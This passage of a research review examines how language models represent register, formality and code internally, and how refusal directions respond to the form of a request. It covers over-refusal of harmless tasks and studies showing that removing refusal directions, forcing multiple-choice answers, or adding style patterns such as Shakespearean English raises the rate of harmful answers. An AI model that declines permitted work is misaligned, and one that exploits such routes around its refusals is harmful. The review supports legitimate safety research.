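The study used 241 sets of matched texts. Most of the texts were a single short sentence. Sets in the Python category had two forms, code and pseudocode. One set paired `def add(x, y): return x + y` with "Define function add that takes x and y and returns x plus y". Sets in the other categories had three forms. A mathematical fact appeared in symbols and in two verbal versions, and an English sentence appeared in highly formal, moderately formal and plain versions.

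The author ran the texts through sparse autoencoders and looked for "specialist" features, which are active on one form of a category and rarely active on other categories. The same feature could be a specialist for both code and pseudocode. To measure how often forms shared specialists, the author compared the top five for each form using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share one feature have a similarity of 1/9, or 0.11.

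The average similarity was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, so different forms of the same content had mostly different specialist features. But when the author compared texts using all their features, including those active on many kinds of text, texts from the same category were more alike than texts from different categories. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was 0.503 within a category and 0.137 between categories. In Gemma, it was 0.825 within a category and 0.695 between categories.

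According to the study, specialist features respond to form, while the representation as a whole follows meaning. This would be consistent with a model that tracks both what a request is about and what form it takes. However, the evidence for code is weak. Only one of the 19 pairs of forms in the averages compares code with pseudocode, and pseudocode is unusual prose. The example above repeats "add", "x" and "y" from the code, so the two texts could have similar representations because they share words. The study's categories also include "formal" and "conversational", so it counts similar activations for two formal sentences as similarity of meaning, when this could equally be similarity of register.

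A further test set the specialists to zero to see whether they affected the output. In Gemma, removing a Spanish specialist changed the model's answer in up to 91% of cases. Removing specialists for formal English changed almost nothing at any layer. The formal English result is only weak evidence that the model ignores formality, because the test used factual completions, such as the year of George Washington's birth, and their answers are the same however formal the question is.

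### Features for informal language

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) dealt with vocabulary more directly by comparing the model's activations on the same word in its literal and slang senses. For example, "fire" appears in a sentence about a big fire in London and in "That movie was straight fire". A feature that only detected the word "fire" would be active in both. The dataset has 2,835 examples in English, 4,527 in Hebrew and 1,259 in Russian.

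They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of the larger model in the forum study, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at each target word into 131,072 features. They did this at layers 9 and 20. For every feature they calculated how much more often it was active on slang than on literal uses:

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

A feature active on 30% of slang uses and 5% of literal uses has a Δ of 0.25. The researchers ranked the features by Δ separately for each language and kept the top 100.

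Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. To estimate how many to expect by chance, Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. The average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7. Three lists of 100 picked at random from 131,072 features would almost never share any. Shuffling is a stricter test than random picking because it leaves each feature's overall activity unchanged, which produces more overlap. Features that are active about half the time show the largest accidental differences, and some of them are common in all three languages.

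Most of the signal was still specific to one language. At layer 20, 210 features were on only one language's list and 30 were on two. No single feature identified slang reliably. One of the best was right 96.6% of the time when it was active, but it was active on only 24% of slang.

The ten shared features at layer 20 also pointed in somewhat similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.152, which is 7.8 times the typical size of their similarity to random features. The researchers describe them as an island, but the features are only loosely aligned, since a cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees.

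The same-word design doesn't isolate formality, because two uses of a word can also differ in meaning and feeling. "Straight fire" is praise, for example, while a fire in London is a disaster. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the features as strongly associated with informal register, not as a pure representation of it. They also note that informality shows up in grammar as well as slang.

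### Steering the formality of the output

To test whether the shared features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten features at layer 20 and scaled the result to length 1. They multiplied this vector by one of six strengths, from −150 to +100, and added it to the residual stream at every token the model generated. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "I think that...", in nine languages at each strength. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

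Three of the languages had supplied the features, and six had not.

| Language | Supplied the features? | Correlation of steering strength with formality |
|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.51 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 |
| German | no | −0.46 |
| Japanese | no | −0.51 |
| Hindi | no | −0.43 |
| Thai | no | −0.50 |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 |
| Amharic | no | −0.44 |

The correlations are negative because steering with a positive multiple makes the text less formal. A correlation of −0.5 means that steering strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation in formality between completions. In the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal, and most of the change came from steering in the informal direction. Steering with random features did not produce the same shift.

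The transfer to new languages is the strongest part of this result, because a vector that had captured only a list of English, Hebrew and Russian slang words would be unlikely to work in Thai. The Russian and Hebrew completions used slang from those languages instead of translated English slang. However, about 10% of completions switched language, mostly to English, so the shared features may be partly tied to English.

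Covering nine languages makes the scores look more certain than they are. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62, and people rated completions in only four of those languages. GPT-4o-mini also rated only formality. Since slang in the dataset can express enthusiasm, the vector might have made the text more enthusiastic as well. Scoring longer completions on Biber's dimensions would show whether the grammar had become more conversational or the model had just added slang.

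### Literary features

Presa and de Oliveira (2026) found in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* that a single feature can change the style of a story. They looked for a feature corresponding to the advice "show, don't tell", which asks writers to convey emotion through physical detail without naming it. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B-IT write 60 scenes under three instructions: to narrate freely, to avoid clichés, and to show without telling. They then looked for a feature that was more active under the third instruction but not the second, to rule out features that respond to any request for better writing.

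The researchers found one such feature in each model. In a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner, steering made Gemma open with the sounds of the restaurant and leave out words for emotions. The evidence is mainly sample passages, so it is not clear how consistent the effect is. The researchers also found a feature in Llama for defamiliarisation, describing something familiar as if it were strange. They did not find one for free indirect discourse, in which a narrator slips into a character's thoughts without writing "she thought". They suggest that this technique depends more on sentence structure than on particular words, and so may involve patterns across several features.

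These techniques are matters of style in Biber and Conrad's sense, but two of the results also apply to register features. First, a feature's effect can depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked Llama about its inner experience, steering the "show, don't tell" feature at the same strength as before made the model describe itself as having a body. Second, some features had misleading names. One in Llama was linked to words such as "comedy" and "comedian", but steering it produced scenes that judges mostly classified as embarrassment.

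### What a feature's label leaves out

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, then check the name by steering the feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this can mislead, because the name describes where the feature is active, not necessarily what it causes.

Their clearest example is a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it, a smaller relative of the Gemma model above. It is most active on passages where the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings or opinions, so a natural name for it is "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three questions about its interests contained a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature at moderate strength reduced this to 61.1%, as one would expect from the name, but it also raised the share of answers written as "we"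 from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained as varied and coherent as before, so the change was not due to the model breaking down.

A similar feature in a small Qwen model also replaced disclaimers with another voice, that of a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases. The researchers then tested all 50 of their top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent case. With only one clean example, it is hard to know how common the problem is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier studies in which names given to features based on their activity also failed causal tests.

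Kialy and colleagues gave the "informal register" features a harder test than most, steering them at several strengths and in several languages. Formality generally fell as the strength increased. But a study that scores only formality could miss other changes, just as scoring the Gemma answers only for disclaimers would have missed the "we" voice.

To check that steered text was coherent, Kialy and colleagues relied largely on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that checks of this kind accepted text full of recycled phrases. Counting repeated phrases in the most strongly steered completions would show whether this problem affected the formality results.

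The evidence supports the claim that models encode at least some differences of register in prose. In one model, features linked to informality also affect how it writes. Refusal, however, depends more on how a model reads the prompt. Kialy and colleagues added their vector while the model was generating text, so their experiment does not show whether the model uses these features when it interprets a casual request. A researcher could test this by removing the features only while the model reads the prompt and checking whether its response changes.

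### What is missing for code

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied code in more detail than the genre probes did. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, they searched two Llama models for neurons that are active mainly on one language, using English and eleven computer languages. They then measured how much worse the models predicted text in each language with those neurons switched off. Switching off the English neurons hurt predictions of English more than predictions of code. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the same kind of selective effect for most of the computer languages but not for Java or C#, which seem to share many neurons with other languages.

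Kargaran and colleagues found some separation between English and code inside language models, but the English came from Wikipedia and the code from GitHub, so the texts also differed in topic and layout. They note that pairs of English and code with the same meaning are hard to obtain. They also found that when the models translated one programming language into another, the middle layers gave high probabilities to English words, so the models don't process code entirely separately from English.

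The strongest causal evidence comes from Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They asked whether a model represents what a program does separately from the language it is written in. They proposed that the model's internal state, Z, is roughly a sum:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

Z₀ is common to all tasks, and strategy means whether the program uses a loop or calls itself repeatedly. If this is right, subtracting the state for "sum the digits in Java" from the state for "multiply the digits in Java" should leave only the change of function. Adding that difference to the state for "sum the digits in Rust" should then make the model write a Rust program that multiplies digits.

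Each prompt described a task and ended with the same text. After the model read the prompt, the researchers blocked it from attending to the description and edited what it had stored at the ending. They calculated each edit from languages other than the one they tested it on. They counted a success if the program passed six tests and showed the intended change.

The edits generally worked in two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B. Christensen and colleagues could change the function, language or strategy separately, or the function and language together, but changing all three at once was much harder. The edits failed in Pythia, an older model with little training on code. The three main models were chosen because they did best among 26 at writing programs without looking back at the description, and they were tested only on tasks they could already solve this way, so the results show what capable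 models can do under favourable conditions.

The separation was also incomplete. When the researchers used an edit calculated from Haskell to change the strategy of a Java program, the result was valid Java written in a style more typical of Haskell.

All of this evidence concerns differences between programming languages. The missing experiment would compare code with English prose. A researcher could ask a model for the same procedure as a Java program and as written instructions, calculate the difference between its two internal states, and apply that difference when the model is asked for another procedure in Java. If the model wrote instructions instead and still described the right procedure, it would have a representation of the difference between code and prose that is separate from content. Testing pseudocode and JSON as well would help separate the effect of formal grammar from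 that of the situation.

It also matters for safety whether a model recognises the same content equally well in chat and in code. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) defines a register-transfer gap that could be adapted to measure this. The study trains probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers using only textbook language, then tests them on other registers. The gap is the drop in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. For example, if a probe scored 0.90 on textbook language and 0.70 on another register, the gap would be 0.20. A researcher could train a probe for harmfulness on chat requests and test it on the same requests written as code. A large gap would mean that the signal the probe learned from chat was weaker or different in code.

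## Whether the internal refusal signal depends on register

The toy model refused when a single score passed a threshold, and the open question was whether register affected that score. Researchers can measure a similar score in real models by finding a direction in the activations that affects refusal and measuring how far each prompt's activations lie along it. They can then compare the scores of prompts that ask for the same thing in different forms. How to interpret the comparison depends on how they found the direction.

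### Computing a refusal direction

The usual method takes a difference in means. A researcher runs a set H of harmful prompts and a set B of harmless ones through the model and records the residual stream, h(x), for each prompt x. The recording comes from one layer and one token, often the last token before the model's answer. The direction v is the harmful average minus the harmless average:

v = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over H − (1/|B|) Σ h(x) over B

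Here |H| and |B| are the numbers of prompts. Dividing v by its length gives v̂, a vector of length 1, and a prompt's score on the direction is h·v̂. Adding a multiple of v̂ to the activations raises the score. To remove the direction altogether, the researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it, which sets the score to zero:

h ← h − (h·v̂) v̂

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers concluded that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

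Averaging cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common but keeps every difference between them, including differences unrelated to harm. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, takes 450 harmful prompts from one dataset and 450 harmless prompts from another. If one dataset contained more commands than the other, v would point partly towards or away from commands.

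Suppose the harmful prompts in the toy model average (0.5, 1.0) on register and danger, and the harmless ones average (−0.5, 0.2). The difference is (1.0, 0.8), which reflects register more than danger. A harmless chat message at (1, 0.2) would score 0.91 along this direction, and a dangerous lab report at (−1, 1) would score −0.16. Steering would not reveal the mistake, because adding the vector still raises the danger number and so still makes the model refuse. If both sets had averaged 0.5 on register, the difference would have been (0, 0.8), which reflects only danger.

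### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model can also represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to the summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), the harmfulness signal appears mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal at the tokens after it. Those later tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

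To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No", and normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal result is hard to interpret because "No" itself resembles a refusal. The harmfulness result is clearer because the direction pushed the model towards a word it would normally use to agree.

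A change of register could therefore weaken the harmfulness signal, as when the toy model underestimated danger in lab reports, or weaken that signal's effect on refusal.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined what refusal draws on in OLMo-3-7B. The study copied parts of the model's activations between requests in 42 matched pairs and measured how much of the change in refusal came with them. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying a broader set of directions for moral content, whereas the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing as directions were added. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. Register could be part of that remainder, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Llama's refusals, unlike OLMo's, appeared to draw on broad moral content.

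Reblitz-Richardson also compared OLMo's refusal direction with the closest equivalent in the base model. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, though matched random comparisons would rarely exceed about half that. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal direction from scratch, using only the post-training examples. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, but it doesn't show that the direction fails on other kinds of text.

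### Several directions for refusing

Models refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same internal direction underlies all these refusals. They used 11 categories of prompt, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests for things a model cannot do. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal or similar response and 32 that did not. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

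Steering along any of these directions made the models refuse more, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction from requests that treated the model as a person produced refusals in which the model said it was not human, and the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues concluded that the directions differ mainly in how they make the model refuse.

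Their main steering results are weak evidence for this, because the steering was so strong that Gemma refused at least 92% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts under every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. The researchers do report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. Removing directions was more informative. Removing one category's direction usually left most refusals of harmful prompts in place, but removing a direction computed from all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87% of them, depending on the model. When the researchers split the activations into sparse autoencoder features, they found a small set that many categories shared and a larger number specific to one or a few.

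*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found separate directions for refusing when the model lacks knowledge and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals in Olmo's tool-use training data may therefore have little effect on the direction for refusing harmful requests.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even sets of five directions failed to capture refusal fully when the tests included prompts that told the model to refuse. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the reasoning text influenced refusal even without steering, and that it partly counteracted steering unless the model could rewrite it. A low score on a refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that such a model will answer.

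### Refusing across tasks

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, came closer to studying register by placing text inside different tasks, such as translating it, judging its sentiment or listing its keywords. They distinguished refusals of harmful requests from over-refusals, where the model declines a harmless task, for example translating a sentence into Hindi, because the text sounds dangerous.

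For each task, they computed one direction for each kind of refusal, then measured how well a single direction could represent the whole set. If every task had the same direction, a single direction would capture 100% of the set.

| Model | Directions for refusing harmful requests | Directions for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

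The directions for refusing harmful requests were similar across tasks in all three models. This is evidence against strong dependence on register, because if a change of context gave the model a different refusal mechanism, the direction computed in one task would differ from the directions computed in the others.

But inputs that share a direction can still score differently. The toy model's second rule, d + 0.4r, uses the same direction for chat and lab reports, yet a lab report scores 0.8 lower than an equally dangerous chat. Maskey and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that each task has its own mechanism, but the shared mechanism may still respond more weakly in some tasks.

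Over-refusal does suggest that context matters. In Llama, the over-refusal directions varied by task, and the model refused 36.7% of the harmless translation prompts and 24% of the keyword prompts, but only 1.6% of the prompts that asked it to label parts of speech. The text inside these prompts was similarly alarming, so the surrounding task seems to have determined the outcome in many cases. This resembles the borderline row of the toy model's table, where a modest contribution from register changes the outcome. If the task can affect refusal in this way, register might too.

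The difference also had practical consequences in Llama. Removing the general refusal direction cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Steering adjusted to each task eliminated over-refusal and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%, which is better but still less than half the original rate.

Maskey and colleagues say that the over-refusal result is clear only for Llama, and the gaps of 4 and 6 points in the other two models support this. Tasks are also an imperfect substitute for registers. The instructions for translation and keyword listing are both short commands in plain English, so the study varied the task much more than the register.

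### Added instructions and answer formats

Two studies held the harmful request roughly constant and changed the rest of the prompt. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions made models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the instructions also appeared to shift the geometry of refusal. Adding a steering vector computed from prompts without the extra instructions was not enough to restore refusal on prompts that had them, but vectors related to instructions rather than refusal did restore it.

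If the instructions had only lowered the prompt's score on a fixed direction, adding that direction at sufficient strength should have restored refusal. It did not, which suggests that a direction computed in one context may not work in another, contrary to what Maskey and colleagues' result on harmful requests implied. However, the geometric evidence comes from a single small model. The instructions also gave the model something else to do, so the drop in refusal could come from what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, without any change in the request's own register.

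Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with open-ended versions of the same questions. To make the open-ended versions, they removed the answer options and reworded about 23% of the questions so that they still made sense. Models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones.

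The internal refusal signal also differed between formats. Questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when asked in open-ended form. In multiple-choice form, the average was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Selecting questions that the model refused in one format exaggerates the gap, which was smaller for questions it refused less often. In Qwen3-8B the difference was weak and the samples were small, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

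Most of the effect came from the instruction to answer with a letter. Llama selected a letter in its middle layers, and the token that usually begins a refusal never became likely. Switching off ten of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that most favoured the letters lowered the correct letter's probability from 77% to about 65% and raised the refusal token's probability from under 1% to about 5%. So choosing a letter competes with refusing, though these heads account for only part of the suppression. Multiple choice is a style pattern in the sense used here, because it fixes the form of the answer. An ordinary change of register leaves the model free to begin with a refusal and might have a much smaller effect.

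### The register of the refusal

Refusals themselves vary in register. A model might decline by warning that something is dangerous and illegal, or by explaining what a language model can and cannot do. Khindkar and Povarova tested whether they could change this wording without stopping the model from refusing. They use "register" to mean vocabulary and framing, a narrower definition than Biber and Conrad's.

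The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-IT ten prompts that asked about its hidden instructions, which it normally declined or deflected by talking about itself as an AI. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and ordinary prompts and added it to the residual stream at layer 20, at the last token of the prompt. They then counted words and phrases about safety, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", in the answers.

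| Steering | Safety phrases per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 |
| Strength 0.5 | 3.95 |
| Strength 1.0 | 7.11 |
| Strength 1.5 | 9.50 |
| Strength 2.0 | 10.37 |
| Random directions | 1.13–2.16 |

The model still refused more than 80% of the time at every steering strength, and its answers stayed coherent. At the highest strength, all ten answers contained at least 3.8 safety phrases per 100 tokens, whereas five of the ten unsteered answers contained none. The opposite experiment, which took a direction from questions about the model itself and added it to harmful requests, worked less well. It raised the rate of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to only 2.75.

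The scoring inflates the main result somewhat because the list of safety phrases includes stock refusals such as "I cannot provide". Part of the increase may therefore be a switch from deflecting to refusing formally. The test also used only ten prompts and one model family, though a smaller Gemma model showed a similar increase at one layer.

Together with Joad and colleagues' steering results, this is fair evidence that refusal directions carry information about the wording of a refusal. It doesn't show that the register of a request affects whether the model refuses. If the refusal direction changes between a casual request and a formal one, the model may just be preparing a refusal in a matching tone. Researchers could help rule this out by measuring the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction, before the template tokens where refusal mainly appears.

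### Crossing content with sentence form

A two-by-two test can separate the effect of harm from the effect of form. The researcher writes a harmful request and a similar harmless one in two sentence forms each, then compares all four versions. If only harm matters, changing the form should not change the result for either request. If only form matters, harmful and harmless requests in the same form should get the same result. The test works for both refusal rates and scores on a refusal direction.

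One direct attempt to test whether an internal refusal direction depends on register is a forum post that moderators rejected for quality. It reports that register had a much larger effect than harm, but it used only 20 sets of sentences and built its direction from stock phrases for refusing and agreeing. Its declarative sentences also contained no request for a model to refuse.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide a much stronger test in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmful commands and 100 similar but harmless ones, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms, including questions, passives and conditionals. Every version still asked for something. The table shows how often Gemma-2 2B refused commands and conditionals.

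| | Command | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 76% |
| Harmless | 25% | 8% |

Harm raised the refusal rate by 75 points for commands and 68 for conditionals. Phrasing the request as a command rather than a conditional raised the rate by 24 points for harmful requests and 17 for harmless ones. Phrasing clearly mattered, but the effect of harm was about three and a half times as large on average. The true effect of phrasing on harmful requests may be larger than 24 points, since the refusal rate for harmful commands had reached 100% and could not go higher.

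The harmless requests in this test sound suspicious by design. Klerings and colleagues also gave everyday commands to three other models, which refused at most 1% of them. So a command alone does not trigger refusal, but it seems to make refusal more likely when a request already looks harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently and likewise found that refusal depended mainly on harm, though alarming words increased refusals of harmless requests.

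To find out where form has its effect, Klerings and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests using only commands, then tested them on the other forms. Accuracy stayed at around 70% in every form. They concluded that the models still recognised harm and that form must interfere with the decision to refuse. This is plausible, but guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a probe that is right 70% of the time on 60 held-out requests in each form could miss a moderate weakening of the harm signal.

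Their steering experiment gives more direct evidence. In the first five layers of Gemma-2 2B, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that raised the refusal signal and were more active on commands than on conditionals, and chose one whose automatic label describes commands and action verbs. Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms. Amplifying the feature turned all 97 answers into refusals, while amplifying random features at the same strength did so about 18% of the time. Amplifying the chosen feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had answered. Suppressing the feature had less effect, producing harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands.

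The researchers describe refusal as a soft "and" between harm and command form. The asymmetry only partly supports this, since refusal would have collapsed when they suppressed the command feature if it strictly required both. Other features may also represent commands, or a strong enough harm signal may trigger refusal on its own.

The feature's success is less surprising given that they chose it by ranking candidates on how much each would raise the refusal signal. They would expect the top candidate to cause refusals whatever it represented. A stronger test than comparing it with random features would be to compare it with features that raise the refusal signal equally well but respond the same way to every sentence form. The feature's label is also uncertain, for the reasons Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give. Similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B caused refusals almost as reliably,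 but their labels mention instructions and guidance, so these features may respond to requests for help rather than to the grammar of commands.

Klerings and colleagues' results are still the best evidence here that the refusal mechanism responds to something other than harm. But the size of the conditional's effect is a poor guide to the size of register's effect, because a conditional differs from a command in one main respect, while a lab report differs from a chat message in pronouns, verbs, nouns and much else. Those differences could add up to a larger effect on refusal, or some could offset others.

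## Refusal when a request changes prose style

Klerings and colleagues varied the grammar of single sentences. Users also ask chatbots for answers in particular forms, such as lists, poems and news stories. The largest study of such requests measured whether they make models more likely to give harmful answers.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, split each harmful request from seven public benchmarks into a style pattern and an intent. In the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks", the pattern is "create a list of" and the intent is "healthy snacks". They used GPT-4o to reduce each harmful request to its intent, using only words from the original, and checked the result with a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. They dropped the requests that had no pattern to remove, about 4% of the total, which left 2,134 requests,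 each with and without its pattern.

The study tested both versions on 36 chat models from seven families and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The attack success rate was higher with the pattern in 32 of them, and two other judge models produced similar trends. Mistral models showed the largest increases, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT models. Gemma and Llama models showed small increases or decreases, so the effect is common but not an inevitable result of post-training.

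### The paired test

Models differ greatly in how often they answer harmful requests, and these differences could hide a small effect of style. A paired t-test avoids this problem by using only the change within each model:

t = mean change / (standard deviation of the changes / √n)

Suppose the attack success rates of three models rise from 10% to 14%, from 30% to 33% and from 50% to 55%. The changes are 4, 3 and 5 points, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so t = 4 / (1/√3) = 6.9. The large differences between the models' success rates do not affect t.

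Xiao and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.0002. If style patterns made no difference on average, a result at least this extreme would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. But the calculation assumes that the 36 models are independent, and nine of them are from the Qwen family and eight from the Gemma family. Models in one family share methods and probably data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect.

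### Attention and training data

To look for a cause, the researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each token when it processes the others. For each model, they subtracted the average attention on the intent from the average attention on the style wording, then compared the difference with the model's increase in attack success. They excluded GPT-4o-mini, leaving 35 models.

Models with relatively more attention on style wording tended to show larger increases. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.456, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Attention therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank (0.456² ≈ 0.21).

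The correlation is weak evidence that attention causes the effect. Mistral models were high on both attention and the size of the increase, and Gemma models were low on both, so any other difference between the families could produce the same correlation. Style wording also tends to come first in a request, and many models attend heavily to the first tokens of a text whatever they are. The correlation disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. On one, the average attack success rate was only 3%, which left little room for differences between models. On the other, the models barely differed in attention.

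Xiao and colleagues also examined the data used to train OLMo models to follow instructions. They counted how often the two-word sequences in each style pattern, such as "create a", appeared in this data. Patterns that had made attacks more successful overlapped more with the data than patterns in requests that still failed.

The wording that caused trouble here was common in post-training, whereas mismatched generalisation might suggest that unfamiliar wording would cause the most. The two are compatible if the wording is common in harmless examples and rare in examples of refusal, because a model could then learn to associate it with helping. The fine-tuning experiments support this explanation. The overlap with post-training data is not enough on its own, since the requests that failed may also have been more obviously harmful.

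### What removing the pattern also removes

The main comparison is flawed because removing a style pattern can also remove the request. "Write an article explaining why bread fails to rise" would become "bread fails to rise", which contains no request. A model might respond to the bare phrase with a definition or ask what the user wants. A judge would count neither response as harmful, so the attack success rate would fall even though the model hadn't refused.

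The shortened requests also lost content. One medical request specified the patients' condition and how a researcher would observe them, but its short version mentioned only "patients". Another lost a restriction on the tools available. Checking whether the short version follows from the original may not catch such losses, because "bread fails to rise" does follow from "rye bread fails to rise". Other short versions kept a verb and read like commands, so the requests did not all change form in the same way.

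Xiao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks report inflated attack success rates, because the rates are lower for the intents alone. But someone who wants harmful help will normally ask in a full sentence, so testing the intents alone could equally understate the risk.

### Adding styles to the same requests

A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers chose 50 intents by hand and added the same set of style patterns to each. The table shows the average change in attack success across the 36 models for the five prose styles. A sixth style, code, added 3.5 points.

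| Style of answer requested | Average change | Models with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| List | +1.5 points | not listed |
| Legal document | +5.1 points | 16 |
| Poem | +10.2 points | 19 |
| News story | +13.4 points | 23 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 points | 31 |

All five patterns turn the intent into an instruction to write something. If the missing instruction explained the main result, they should all have increased attack success by a similar amount. Asking for a list added less than one successful request per model, while asking for Shakespearean English added about 14. This difference is better evidence for an effect of style than the comparison of 2,134 pairs.

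The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Fewer than half became more vulnerable when asked for a legal document, yet the average rose by 5 points, so some must have become much more vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues included poems and Shakespearean English as stress tests, not as typical uses. A news story differs from a list in content as well as style, since it includes events and people.

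### Changing the register of the request

A request for a poem can be written in plain chat English, so these experiments mostly varied the register of the answer. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) varied the register of the request, comparing formal newspaper Bengali with the casual mixture of Bengali and English that young Bangladeshis use in messages. Two native speakers labelled the register of a sample and agreed almost perfectly, so readers could clearly tell the two versions apart.

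The 18 models gave partly or fully harmful answers to 63.3% of the newspaper-style requests and 45.8% of the casual ones. Among matched requests, the gap was 17 points. The direction of the gap fits Wei and colleagues' hypothesis, because casual messages are closer to the chats in safety training data.

About two-thirds of the gap came from partly harmful answers. Fully harmful answers rose only from 7.7% to 13.5%. The boundary between the two categories was also unreliable. Two human annotators sorting answers into four categories had a Cohen's kappa of 0.286, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One widely used safety classifier had a kappa of 0.014 with the study's main judge, apparently because its threshold for labelling an answer unsafe was higher.

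The formal and casual requests differed in framing as well as register. The formal ones were framed as newspaper investigations, and the casual ones as appeals to a friend or pleas in an emergency. The researchers read 200 of the partly or fully harmful answers to formal requests and found that 97% were written as newspaper articles. The models may therefore have responded more to the apparent task of writing journalism than to formal grammar. Testing formal appeals for help and casual requests for articles would separate these explanations.

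### Related results from attack research

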